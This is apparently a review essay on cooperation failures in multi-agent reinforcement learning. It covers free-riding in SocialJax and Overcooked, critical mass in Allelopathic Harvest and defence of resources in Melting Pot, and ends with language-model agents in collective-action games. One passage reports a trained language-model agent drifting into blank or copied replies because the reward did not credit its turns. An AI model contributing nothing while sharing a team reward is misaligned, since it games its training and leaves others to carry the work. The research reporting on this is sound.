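| Gift Refinement | 105 | 1 | 505 | 505 |

Full sharing did better than individual rewards in every game, so it removed more free-riding than it caused. The amount of sharing needed varied widely. In Gift Refinement, where tokens grow in value when agents give them away, reducing the sharing ratio from 1 to 0.75 lowered the return from 505 to 342. Harvest needed less sharing when walls divided the apples between rooms, because a single greedy agent could do less damage.

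In this version of Cleanup, at least three agents have to clean before apples grow, and agents with individual rewards got no apples. Agents with a fully shared reward got a return of 970, while those with a ratio of 0.5 got 1,780. Returns at 0.5 varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 340, but the difference of 810 between the two returns is more than twice that.

Incentives alone can't easily explain why agents did worse in Cleanup when they shared more of the reward. A fully shared reward gives no agent a reason to eat while the others clean, because every apple counts equally for all of them. Guo and colleagues suggest that a partly individual reward helps agents learn which of their own actions earned it. An agent that eats an apple then gets more from it than the others do, which makes it easier to learn that eating apples is useful. If this is right, designers should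 share only enough of the reward to remove the dilemma.

### Free-riding in every run of Overcooked

SocialJax has no separate penalty for effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds one in a small version of Overcooked. Both agents get a reward of 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in a pot. An agent also loses 0.2 for each move and 2 for each collision, and its partner doesn't share these losses.

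All 30 training runs of pairs using IPPO, the independent policy-gradient method, ended in free-riding, though each began from a different random start. One agent carried the onions while the other avoided moving and collected the same team reward. The worker had little reason to stop, because moving and potting an onion earns it a reward of 11, enough to offset the penalty for 55 moves.

The free-riding became obvious when Qu and colleagues paired agents from different runs. A free-rider did well with a worker, but two free-riders together achieved little because each left the work to the other. Training scores alone would not have shown this, since every free-rider had trained with a worker.

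Qu and colleagues use a volunteer's dilemma to explain the result. Two players each get 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. If one always works and the other never does, the worker gets 0.6, the other gets 1, and neither would gain by changing.

One remedy is to train each agent to be averse to uncertainty about its partner. During training, the agent faces an imaginary opponent in place of its partner. The opponent tries to lower the agent's return but is penalised for departing from the partner's actual behaviour. Raising the parameter τ makes the agent more risk-averse by reducing this penalty.

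For a free-rider, the most harmful change is that its partner stops working. Suppose the partner works 95% of the time. On average, free-riding is worth 0.95 and working is worth 0.6. With τ = 1, the risk-adjusted value of free-riding is

−(1/τ) ln(0.95e⁻ᵗ + 0.05), with t = τ,

or about 0.92, so the agent still prefers to free-ride. With τ = 10 it is only 0.30, and working becomes the better choice. Qu and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric two-player games. They measure free-riding by the gap δ between the two players' expected costs, and show that no equilibrium has a larger gap if τ is above C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how randomly the players act.

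In Overcooked, both agents worked when τ was 10. They also earned more than the IPPO pairs and did almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners. Free-riding still emerged in pairs with a small τ.

Risk aversion had the opposite effect in the Stag Hunts of Slumbers and colleagues and Gonzales and colleagues, where it led agents to give up the joint hunt. A risk-averse agent avoids depending on its partner in both kinds of game, but in Overcooked it does so by carrying the onions itself, because one agent can do the job alone. The remedy therefore suits tasks that one volunteer can complete, and might well make matters worse when the task needs everyone.

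Removing free-riding also doesn't always raise the group's total. In the two-player game, one worker and one free-rider get 1.6 between them, while two workers get 1.2. The second worker is useful mainly in case the first stops working.

Qu and colleagues also applied the method to language models, training pairs to debate school mathematics problems. When they paired models of different sizes that had trained separately, both models gave the right final answer more often. The gain was 2 to 4 percentage points for most pairs and 14 for one. The benefit here seems to come more from resisting a partner's wrong answers than from sharing effort.

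### Idle partners in language-model teams

Lazy agents also appear when researchers train language models to reason in pairs. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and checks the work and a second carries out the steps. The agents take turns until they reach an answer. Both use the same model with different instructions. The only reward is for the final answer, and training applies it equally to every turn.

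As training went on, the second agent often gave blank replies or repeated what the planner had said. To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model from using that agent's message and recorded how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the second agent's influence fell towards zero while the planner's grew.

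Training also did not improve the results. On the mathematics test MATH500, the untrained pair scored 75.0 and the trained pair 74.4. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6. Across seven tests, the trained pair averaged 52.0, below the 55.1 of a single model trained on its own.

Writing doesn't reduce either agent's own reward, so the first cause of idleness doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. The model therefore learns more strongly from short conversations, and conversations with an idle agent tend to be short.

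The explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also penalises short conversations less when the answer is wrong. But the same division should give each turn in a short conversation more weight, so the formula should penalise short conversations more in that case. The bias clearly favours short conversations only when the answer is right.

To fix this, they removed the division by the number of turns and gave extra credit to messages that influenced the next one, averaging over messages with similar content so that the wording mattered less. They also let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it for this if ignoring the discarded work raised the model's confidence in a correct final answer or lowered it in a wrong one.

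| Training method | Average of seven tests, 7-billion-parameter model | Average, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| ReMA with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Under the new method, both agents' influence rose during training. Leaving out any one part of the method lowered the scores. On a set of Olympiad problems, for example, the full method scored 52.3, compared with 47.9 when the division was kept and 45.3 without credit for influence. The formula was therefore only part of the problem, and better credit also helped. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading message can influence the next one as much as a helpful message.

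### One reward for a whole organisation

Finer credit of this kind is still rare in language-model training. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 84 selected works. Ten used a shared reward, four individual rewards and 15 a mixture, while most of the rest used other kinds of reward or none. Only one explicitly estimated the effect of a single message by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it.

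Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) show in *Avalon-M1* that a team can learn without such methods. A lead agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them use the same 120-billion-parameter model. Training adds up the whole organisation's rewards, compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, and applies the result equally to everything the agents wrote.

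Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests, including results for the model working alone and in teams, rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a difficult test of mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists available. Teams did better than the single agent on 12 of the 16 tests, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

Several features of the training probably discouraged idleness. Each task had a time limit, so agents could earn more before the deadline by working in parallel. The whole team lost reward if the lead agent hired fewer specialists than it was allowed. In some environments, Zarov and colleagues excluded attempts that earned nothing, to stop the model from learning that inaction was safe. Effort carried no individual penalty, so only the credit problem remained. Large batches can reduce that problem, just as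 many trials would help agent 2 in the two-orchard example. Training began with batches of 200 groups, each made up of 16 attempts at one task.

The result weakens the claim that a shared reward must produce lazy agents, but much of the teams' advantage came from doing more computation. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the gain, although it took about three times as long. Cooperation did not improve consistently in separate tests of collective action. Zarov and colleagues did not compare their method with one that gave each agent its own credit, so some specialists may have contributed little while the team improved. The developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, trained only the agent that directs the others, partly because they could not tell which of its helpers deserved credit.

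## Starting a joint effort and keeping it going

An agent may stay out of a joint effort because too few others are likely to join, or because enough others already have. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied both obstacles in Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game that Vinitsky and colleagues later adapted. Köster and colleagues call these the start-up problem and the free-rider problem, terms from the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver. Groups in the game faced the start-up problem first, and those that got past it then stalled because of free-riding.

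### Five colours of berry

In Allelopathic Harvest, 24 agents share a grid with 685 berry plants. Each episode lasts 8,000 steps and starts with 137 plants in each of five colours, all of them unripe. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its preferred colour and 1 for a ripe berry of any other colour. Eating a berry makes the plant unripe again, and any agent can use a planting beam to change an unripe plant to another colour. Planting gives no direct reward and takes time the agent could have spent eating.

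A plant ripens faster when more plants share its colour, and each additional plant of that colour raises the rate by more than the last. For example, if the rate were proportional to the square of the colour's share of all plants, plants split evenly among five colours would ripen at 1/25 of the rate they would if they were all the same colour.

The agents therefore do best by agreeing on one colour, but they disagree about which. An agent that prefers red gets 2 for each red berry and 1 for each yellow one. It still does far better when all the plants are yellow than when the colours are evenly mixed. At the illustrative rate, it would have 25 times as many berries to eat and get about 20 times as much reward. The reward rises less than the number of berries because a fifth of the berries in the mixture would be red, and so worth 2 each.

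Köster and colleagues prove that each of the five single-colour states is an equilibrium. Suppose all the plants are yellow and one agent changes a share δ of them to red. The yellow plants then ripen more slowly, and the few red ones hardly ripen at all. If F(x) is the ripening rate of a colour with share x, the agent gains only if a red berry is worth more to it than

[F(1) − F(1 − δ)] ÷ F(δ)

yellow berries. With the squared rate, this equals 2/δ − 1. An agent that could change 5% of the plants would gain only if red were worth more than 39 times as much as yellow, and in most of the experiments it was worth twice as much.

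In Allelopathic Harvest, plants keep their colour after agents eat the berries, so a field of one colour needs no upkeep, unlike the river in Cleanup. The agents have work to do only because every episode starts with a mixture of colours.

### Separating the two problems

Köster and colleagues compared four settings, which differed in the colours at the start and in whether the agents preferred the same colour:

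| Plants at the start | Agents' preferences | Problems present | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| one colour | all the same | none | most |
| one colour | four groups of six | unequal rewards | as many |
| five colours | all the same | free-riding | fewer |
| five colours | four groups of six | free-riding and start-up | fewest |

When the plants all started yellow, agents with different colour preferences left them yellow and ate as many berries in total as agents that all preferred yellow.

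When the plants started in five colours, agents with the same preference spread that colour but never covered the whole field. Köster and colleagues attribute the shortfall to free-riding. Some of it is unavoidable, because even a fully cooperative group would need time to plant. But if each use of the beam changes one plant, covering the field takes only 548 changes, or about 23 per agent in an episode of 8,000 steps. Training a group on a shared reward would show how much of the shortfall is due to free-riding.

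The four rival groups did worst. They zapped one another more, and no colour spread far.

The main obstacle at the start was disagreement about which colour to plant. Fear that nobody else will help doesn't fully explain the agents' failure, because agents that all preferred the same colour started planting it without any assurance that others would too. In another test, agents that got the same reward for every colour also managed to concentrate on fewer colours. Fear may matter more when a task strictly requires several agents, since here an agent that plants alone still makes its colour ripen slightly faster.

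One result looks like purely a failure to get started. When all 24 agents preferred red but the plants started yellow, the agents made little effort to change them. Every agent would have got twice as much reward per berry from a red field, but the first to plant red would have slowed the yellow plants and got little in return.

### Critical mass

A critical mass is the number of participants an effort needs before it can sustain itself. To look for one, Köster and colleagues varied how many agents preferred yellow and divided the rest evenly among red, green and blue. When the yellow group was small, agents hardly planted the most common colour. Above a certain group size, this planting rose quickly. A large yellow group seemed necessary for success but didn't guarantee it. In all seven runs where the agents ate many berries, yellow had spread widely.

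In the M-of-N game, the tipping point depends on how likely the other agents are to take part, while in Allelopathic Harvest it depends on how many agents gain by working towards the same colour. When that group is large, each member has more help and fewer rivals replanting what it has planted, so its effort is less likely to be wasted.

### Why planting stops at 58%

Even successful groups did not make all the plants one colour. Köster and colleagues found that once the most common colour covered about 58% of the plants, agents no longer had enough incentive to spread it further, whether or not they preferred it. All would have gained from a larger share, but each did better by eating while others planted.

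An agent that plants gets only about 1/24 of the extra berries, but it gives up all the reward it could have earned in that time. This loss probably grows as the colour spreads, because there are few ripe berries early in an episode and plenty later.

The agents gave up a lot by stopping at 58%. Because the ripening rate depends on the square of the share of the field a colour covers, a colour at 58% ripens at about a third of its full speed. Changing the remaining 288 plants would take only 12 more uses of the beam per agent. The 58% figure comes from this game and would probably change with a different group size or ripening rule.

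Which obstacle matters more therefore depends on how far the effort has got. Rival groups fail before free-riding becomes the main problem, while a group that shares one preference gets started and then stalls. The remedies differ too. An extra reward for planting could help a group that has stalled at 58%, but four rival groups might just collect it by replanting one another's berries.

### Planting a colour one doesn't prefer

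Rival groups can sometimes settle on one colour if they train for longer. Köster and colleagues ran longer experiments with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, in which the largest group preferred red. At first each group planted its own colour, and green and yellow remained common alongside red. Then the agents that preferred blue began to plant red, followed by those that preferred yellow. Total planting fell throughout, which suggests that agents were undoing less of one another's work. Runs from other random starts gave similar results.

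Köster and colleagues call such an outcome a convention. They measure it by comparing the actual colours with those that would result if every agent worked only for its own preference, which would make 46% of the plants red. By their count, the game has at least 11 stable states: the even mixture, five in which one colour stalls near 58%, and five in which one colour covers everything. The agents rarely reached a single-colour state unless they started in one.

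Which berry colour spreads depends on more than how many agents prefer it. With four equal groups, making one colour brighter determined which colour spread, although brightness had no effect on reward. Eight agents could also shift the field towards their preferred colour when 16 others preferred a different one, but only if the eight received a very high reward for it.

In six runs by Köster and colleagues, groups were generally more successful at spreading their colour when all their members had equally strong preferences. The researchers trained three groups of eight agents. In two of them, every agent got a reward of 3 for its preferred berry. In the third, the rewards ranged from 2 to 5, with the same average. Köster and colleagues had expected the varied group to do better, because a few strongly motivated agents might start planting and draw in the rest. They conclude that a group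 has to act alike to reach critical mass. But each agent that gets 5 has to be balanced by at least two that get less than 3, so the varied group may have done worse because it had more weakly motivated members than strongly motivated ones.

In a further test, Köster and colleagues drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 trained networks, so the most common preference changed from one episode to the next. The agents did not adjust their choice of colour to the players present. Their conventions were habits formed over many episodes, as one would expect from learners that adjust to past rewards and don't plan ahead. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents able to plan might overcome the free-riding that stopped these agents.

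### Zapping made agreement harder

Agents in this game can zap a rival with a beam, which removes the rival for 200 steps. When Köster and colleagues disabled the beam, groups settled more fully on one colour. Agents zapped one another more when walls divided the map into four connected areas, probably because rivals could not escape as easily.

The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues used zapping to establish a colour, but they had a built-in motive to follow the group. The agents of Köster and colleagues were guided only by their own reward. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

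### Other versions and another world

Köster and colleagues tested only one game and one family of learners, so the two problems might not arise in the same order elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the same order in a version of the game with 16 agents and three colours. The risk that too few others will contribute discourages agents from contributing early in training, and the gain from free-riding discourages them later. In this version, a plant's ripening rate rises only in proportion to its colour's share. But a colour with a larger share also has more plants, so its total output rises with the square of its share, and agents still gain by agreeing on one colour.

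Over 20 runs, groups whose agents learned what others punished raised the average share of the leading colour from a third at the start of each episode to above 50%. Agents in these groups were more likely to be zapped for free-riding, or for planting the second most common colour, than for planting the leading one, so zapping discouraged both free-riding and splitting between colours. The two studies share several researchers and use similar learning algorithms, so this result is more an extension than an independent check.

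An undated draft, *Altared Environments*, used a different algorithm, PPO, in a similar game. When 16 agents could fine one another 10 at no loss to themselves, they failed to agree on a colour. In a second condition, an agent gained 10 by zapping anyone whose latest work wasn't planting red, and lost 10 by zapping an agent that had planted red. Halfway through an episode in this condition, more than 95% of the plants were red. Some agents still free-rode or planted other colours, but fewer did so when a display in the middle of the map showed the approved colour.

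The designers of this experiment solved the start-up problem by choosing the colour, and reduced free-riding by rewarding agents for punishing it. The reported group rewards leave out what agents gained or lost by zapping others, so they don't measure the losses from enforcement. The failure under free zapping suggests that agents' difficulty in agreeing isn't limited to one algorithm. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives language-model agents a related problem, where they must learn which of several "chieftains" their group follows when it chooses a crop.

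Agents that have learned one convention may also have to join a group with another. In one Allelopathic Harvest test in *Melting Pot 2.0*, four agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green, and have to go along with the majority. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used this game and three others, in which entrants' agents had to work with unfamiliar partners. Of the eight entries it analyses in detail, the one judged best at Allelopathic Harvest was usually weak at the other games, so skill at it is a poor guide to how well agents cooperate elsewhere.

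Both obstacles also appear in the quite different world of *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), where agents can forage for a wild plant or put effort into growing a crop, which includes watering it and removing a competing plant. Farming emerged only when the wild plant grew slowly enough and the population was small. When the wild plant grows fast, foraging is an attractive alternative to starting a farm, much like hunting the hare in a Stag Hunt. In populations above about five, agents that ate the crop without working prevented farming from emerging.

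However, when new agents could inherit the policies of existing ones, farming populations grew to as many as 32 agents, the simulation's limit. A large group may therefore be able to sustain a joint effort that it could not have started at that size, if it begins small and newcomers copy agents that already do the work.

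## Defending a resource

Agents that have to protect food may learn to cooperate against intruders, or each may learn to drive the others away and keep the food for itself. The outcome depends mainly on how many agents it takes to defend the food and whether the defenders share one reward. When one agent can defend the food alone, the need to defend it tends to divide the group.

### Overharvesting and tagging

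In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of independent Q-learners in Commons Harvest, the original version of the Harvest game. A picked apple grows back sooner when more apples remain nearby. Once agents have stripped an area, nothing grows there until the next episode. In the version that *Melting Pot 2.0* describes, the chance of regrowth per step is 2.5% with three or more apples nearby and 0.1% with one, so the average wait rises from 40 steps to 1,000, about the length of an episode.

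As in Gathering, each agent has a beam that temporarily removes a rival, here for 25 steps. Tagging a rival takes time that the agent could have spent eating.

An agent on its own learned to leave enough apples to keep them growing. Groups went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, the agents were poor harvesters and apples stayed plentiful. Tagging brought no benefit, so they stopped doing it.
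2. They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
3. From about episode 1,500, they discovered that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for the tagger. They gradually learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

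The recovery happened because tagging kept some agents out of play, so fewer were eating at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

More agents also tagged than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging, however many others tagged. Self-interest therefore led all of them to tag, although the group's average reward was highest when seven of them did not tag.

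### Private territory

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent in a group of twelve to find out whether it would claim part of the map. The agent settled in a small area, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining map and collected fewer apples than the tagger. An agent that can exclude others has a reason to leave some apples unharvested, because it will eat whatever grows from them.

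In another experiment, every agent could tag others, and walls enclosed parts of the map. Rewards were more unequal where the walls made it easier to keep other agents out. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps where regions were hard to defend.

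### One, two or no defenders

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned this game into three environments for 16 agents. In the open version, no agent can hold a patch of apples. In the closed version, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend. In the partnership version, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents.

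The table shows the average reward per agent at the end of training. The ranges cover three learning algorithms.

| Version | Defenders needed | Individual rewards | Shared reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | no defence possible | 16 | 51–66 | 30 |
| Closed | one | 51–99 | 17–28 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | two | 19–21 | 20–45 | 0.2 |

On the open map, agents with individual rewards did worse than agents that moved at random, because they stripped the apple patches. They did much better on the closed map, where an agent inside a room can zap anyone who comes down the corridor. Its future supply of apples then depends only on how it harvests them. Defence thus splits a 16-agent problem into several single-agent problems, which ordinary reinforcement learning handles well.

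Agents with a shared reward did poorly on the closed map, and not because of their incentives, since they would have earned more by behaving exactly as the individual learners did. They must have failed to learn, perhaps because a reward averaged over 16 agents gives little information about the value of guarding one corridor.

Walls don't always help this much. In the SocialJax version of Harvest, individual learners did only slightly better with two closed rooms than on an open map, although the two maps may not have the same number of apples.

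Agents do not always need private territory to conserve a resource. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) presents a training method that encourages actions benefiting both sides of an interaction. Five agents trained this way shared an open map with two greedy ones. Their average score was 1.63, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a selfish baseline agent after long training.

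### Trained agents among strangers

An agent's high score in training may depend on how its training partners behave. Melting Pot therefore tests agents with partners they didn't train with. It uses a separately trained population of agents, called bots, and mixes them with the agents under test, which can no longer learn. Only the tested agents' rewards count. In some tests the bots are a small minority, and in others the tested agents are in the minority.

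Agents that had learned to hold a room on the closed map coped well with strangers, because an agent that controls its own entrance doesn't depend on its neighbours' restraint. With V-MPO, the algorithm that did best there, agents with individual rewards averaged 99 in training. They still averaged 97 when two aggressive bots joined fourteen of them, and 81 as visitors, when four of them joined twelve such bots. V-MPO agents with a shared reward fell from 26 in training to 5 as visitors.

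These scores are averages, so they don't show how many agents were left outside with nothing. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that agents could share the apples more equally by taking turns harvesting, but its developers had never seen agents learn to do this.

### Peaceful borders in Territory

In the Territory environments, agents claim pieces of wall instead of eating apples. A claimed piece becomes active after 100 steps, and its owner then receives a reward of 1 about every 100 steps. An agent can permanently destroy a piece by zapping it twice. Zapping another agent removes that agent for the rest of the episode and frees everything it had claimed.

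In the Rooms version, each of nine agents starts in its own room, with walls it can claim. The agents can divide the map peacefully by staying in their rooms. An agent that breaks through a wall may gain a neighbour's territory, but it destroys part of the resource and leaves its own room unguarded. Its neighbours then have a reason to invade too, so one attack can start a wider conflict.

Two of the three algorithms with individual rewards did well in training, with average scores of 236 and 220 per agent. When an aggressive bot replaced one of the nine agents, the averages fell to 186 and 158. A single agent placed among eight aggressive bots scored only 27 with one algorithm and 6 with the other. An agent trained specifically for that situation scored 273, so much higher scores were possible. Leibo and colleagues designed these tests partly to find out whether agents at peace had forgotten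 how to defend themselves, and the scores suggest that many had.

### Defence by a team with one reward

Defenders that share a reward have no reason to drive one another away. Garg, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Escort Teams via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained escorts to protect a vehicle, the payload, by pushing moving obstacles aside as it crossed a crowded area. All the escorts received the same reward, which rose when the payload reached its goal and fell after a collision or when obstacles came within five metres of the payload. They also used the same policy, though each acted on its own sensor readings and couldn't send messages.

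Without escorts, a payload that had learned to dodge obstacles itself reached its goal in about 2% of runs with more than 20 obstacles. With two escorts, it succeeded in 24% of runs with 90 obstacles. Three trained escorts protected it about as well as five in a fixed formation. Garg and colleagues also trained teams of one to six escorts. When they removed one of four escorts during a run, the other three took about three seconds to reposition.

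The escorts therefore learned to coordinate, but the design gave them few conflicting interests, because they could not keep the payload for themselves and effort carried no separate penalty. They also had no adversary, since the obstacles were a crowd that was not trying to reach the payload.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, studied defence against an opponent that also learns. In their game, Lux, two teams gather fuel and build cities on a grid, and the team with more city tiles at the end wins. A team can have up to 1,000 units on the largest map. The units learned to build cities in long rows that kept the enemy out. Workers also formed diagonal lines, which enemy workers couldn't pass through because they can move only up, down, left or right. The workers in a line advanced and retreated together,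 and when one died, another nearby took its place.

These lines became more common as training went on. But a single neural network controlled every unit on a team, and in the last phase of training it was rewarded only for winning or losing, so a worker that died holding the line lost no reward of its own. Chen and colleagues chose central control partly because working out each unit's contribution would have been impractical. The result shows that learning can discover an effective formation, but leaves open whether separate agents would choose to stand in it.

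### Two entrances and separate rewards

In the partnership version of Commons Harvest, an agent in a room with two entrances has to rely on its partner to guard one of them and to leave enough apples on the trees. If the partner does each independently 80% of the time, it does both only 64% of the time. An agent that doubts its partner can eat the apples immediately, which resembles hunting hare in a Stag Hunt.

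Agents with individual rewards earned 19 to 21 on this map, compared with 51 to 99 on the closed one. This is the most direct evidence on defence that takes a second agent, and it goes against the idea that needing one another is enough to make agents cooperate. The maps also differ in layout, so the need for a second defender may not explain the whole drop. Sharing the reward more than doubled the score with two of the algorithms but made almost no difference with the third.

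Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents found this kind of trust hard to learn, so they needed another way to create bots that would be good partners. During training, they penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each bot came to treat the line as a wall, guarding its own entrance and eating only from its own side. The penalty in effect split each shared room into two single-agent rooms, which the bots could learn to manage.

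When four V-MPO agents with individual rewards joined twelve of these good partners, their average reward rose from 21 to 35. Agents trained with the other two algorithms did not earn more with these partners. For V-MPO agents with a shared reward, the average fell from 45 in training to 5. This may be because visitors first have to get into a room, and an agent that receives the same reward whoever gets in has little reason to hurry.

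*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a four-agent version of the partnership map, but gives each agent the goal of collecting an apple and never being zapped. An agent can achieve this without holding a room, so the study doesn't test joint defence.

### When a resource needs more than two defenders

Defence by three or more agents with separate rewards remains largely untested. A good experiment would keep the map, the food and the intruders the same and vary only the number of guards needed. In the orchard with five agents, the main views predict different results:

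- If needing one another is enough, agents should defend the orchard most reliably when it needs all five.
- If agents settle for the safe option, five should be the hardest number. Early guards would usually find themselves too few, and would learn to eat what they could before the intruders came.
- If free-riding is the main obstacle, the trouble should appear when the orchard needs some of the agents but not all. With three needed, two agents would stay idle at best, and at worst too few would guard.
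- If cooperation depends on punishment, groups that can fine absent guards should keep orchards that other groups lose.

The partnership results fit the second prediction best, but they don't show whether the agents avoided joint defence because it was risky or never discovered how to do it.

The predator-prey games in *Melting Pot 2.0* come close to such an experiment, although the prey defend themselves rather than a resource. A predator can't eat its target if nearby prey outnumber nearby predators, so the number of defenders needed depends on how many predators attack. Prey are safer in a herd, but a prey that leaves the herd is more likely to reach food first. On some maps, prey can also avoid relying on the herd by carrying acorns, each worth 18 apples, to tall grass that predators can't enter.

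Agents can stay close together without cooperating. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), prey learned to crowd together, although more of them would have survived if all had turned away from the predator. One agent learned at a time, and the others then copied its policy. An agent that left the crowd while the rest stayed was more likely to become the target, so none had a reason to leave first. The paper compares this with mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If no agent would gain by rejoining others after all had turned away, the crowding would be closer to a coordination failure.

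### Guarding an offer

Agents may also need to defend food while they trade it. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) trained four agents with separate policies in a world with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent gets ten times as much reward per step for eating both foods as for eating one. Agents receive a large penalty for being in the dark, so they gather food by day and spend the night around a campfire. They can put food down and pick it up, but the game has no trading rule and no weapon.

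After about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents began to trade. In four of five runs they formed two pairs. Partners stood a cell apart. Each put down half a unit of food, then moved to the other's cell to collect what was there. This takes longer than swapping on one cell, but it gives an agent time to take back its food if its partner offers nothing.

To test this explanation, Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat. The agent either tried to grab its partner's food without offering any, or made an offer and then took it back. Every partner in all four runs protected its food. Losing half a unit would have reduced an agent's reward by only about 0.5, while a completed trade added about 4.5. Agents may therefore have kept guarding their offers mainly because doing so gave their partners a reason to trade honestly.

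The agents were less careful about outsiders. When the researchers sent an agent from the other pair to interfere, it took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs refused to trade while an outsider stood next to them, and some stopped after a theft, but others ignored the intruder. Garbus and Pollack suggest that a pair's response depends on its training. If both pairs discovered trading at about the same time, outsiders soon had a better option than stealing, so the traders had little practice in stopping them.

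In the fifth run, two agents gathered from the same fruit patch, but only one had a regular trading partner. That partner learned to leave some greens on the ground for the other gatherer before each trade. When the researchers prevented this, the other gatherer stood in the way and disrupted the trade. The traders had no weapon to drive it off, so the partner relied on gifts of food to keep it from interfering.

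## Whether the findings carry over to language-model agents

The agents in most of the earlier experiments began with random behaviour and learned only from rewards, whereas a language model has already learned from human writing, including textbook accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma and many appeals to do one's share. It can read the rules before its first move, reason about what the other agents will do and, in some experiments, talk to them. This could remove a major obstacle to joint tasks, since an agent that understands a stag hunt doesn't have to discover by chance that hunting the stag together brings a higher reward. But a model may also repeat a familiar answer, such as contributing an equal share, in a game where that answer is unsuitable.

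A few researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models in groups. More often, researchers describe a game to an already trained model in a prompt and record its choices. The model can respond to earlier rounds included in the prompt, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next. Its choices reflect tendencies from its earlier training, which may differ from what it would learn if trained on the game's rewards.

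### Games played by a model trained in teams

Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1, their model trained on a shared team reward, in several collective-action games at ten points between steps 50 and 200 of its training. The model had trained on teamwork in areas such as software and mathematics but not on these games, so any change in how it played had to carry over from that teamwork.

In the public goods game, agents contributed 49% of their endowment at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. They always contributed generously in the first round, but from step 150 their contributions declined over the rounds. Nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of these later runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. This supports the view that cooperation depends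 on punishment, although contribution rates alone don't show whether agents had to punish anyone or the threat was enough.

In the stag hunt, eight agents played three rounds. A hunt succeeded only if at least six agents chose stag, while choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. Over training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. If each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, six or more would have done so in only 24% of rounds, but about half the hunts succeeded. So agents in the same group tended to make the same choice, as expected near a tipping point. In one example, an agent that had seen four others hunt stag and fail reasoned that six were unlikely to do so next time, and chose hare.

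As training went on, agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often, but they didn't mention self-interest more often. This is the closest match to the view that agents settle for the safe option. Avalon-M1 became more cautious without training on the hunt, whereas the simple learners stopped hunting the stag after failed hunts.

In another game, eight agents were split into two rival teams. They could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them to harm the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight. As the agents trained in these teams, spending against the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% around step 150, then rose to 10% to 12% by the end. Agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent this way or gave them to their own team. The common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens.

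Free-riding was rare in a game where two members of an eight-agent crew had to leave, and die, so that the air would last for the other six. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. At first too many left, with 0.73 unnecessary deaths per run at step 50, but later agents coordinated better. At step 200, two of 30 runs ended in disaster. The crew drew lots, but most of those chosen refused to go, and nobody took their place. A lottery, like a rota for the lever in Escape Room, can settle who should act without giving them a reason to act.

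These results follow one model through one training run, so they don't show that the shared reward caused the swings.

### Reaching a target or risking everything

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prompted five models to play a collective-risk game. Six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with probability p.

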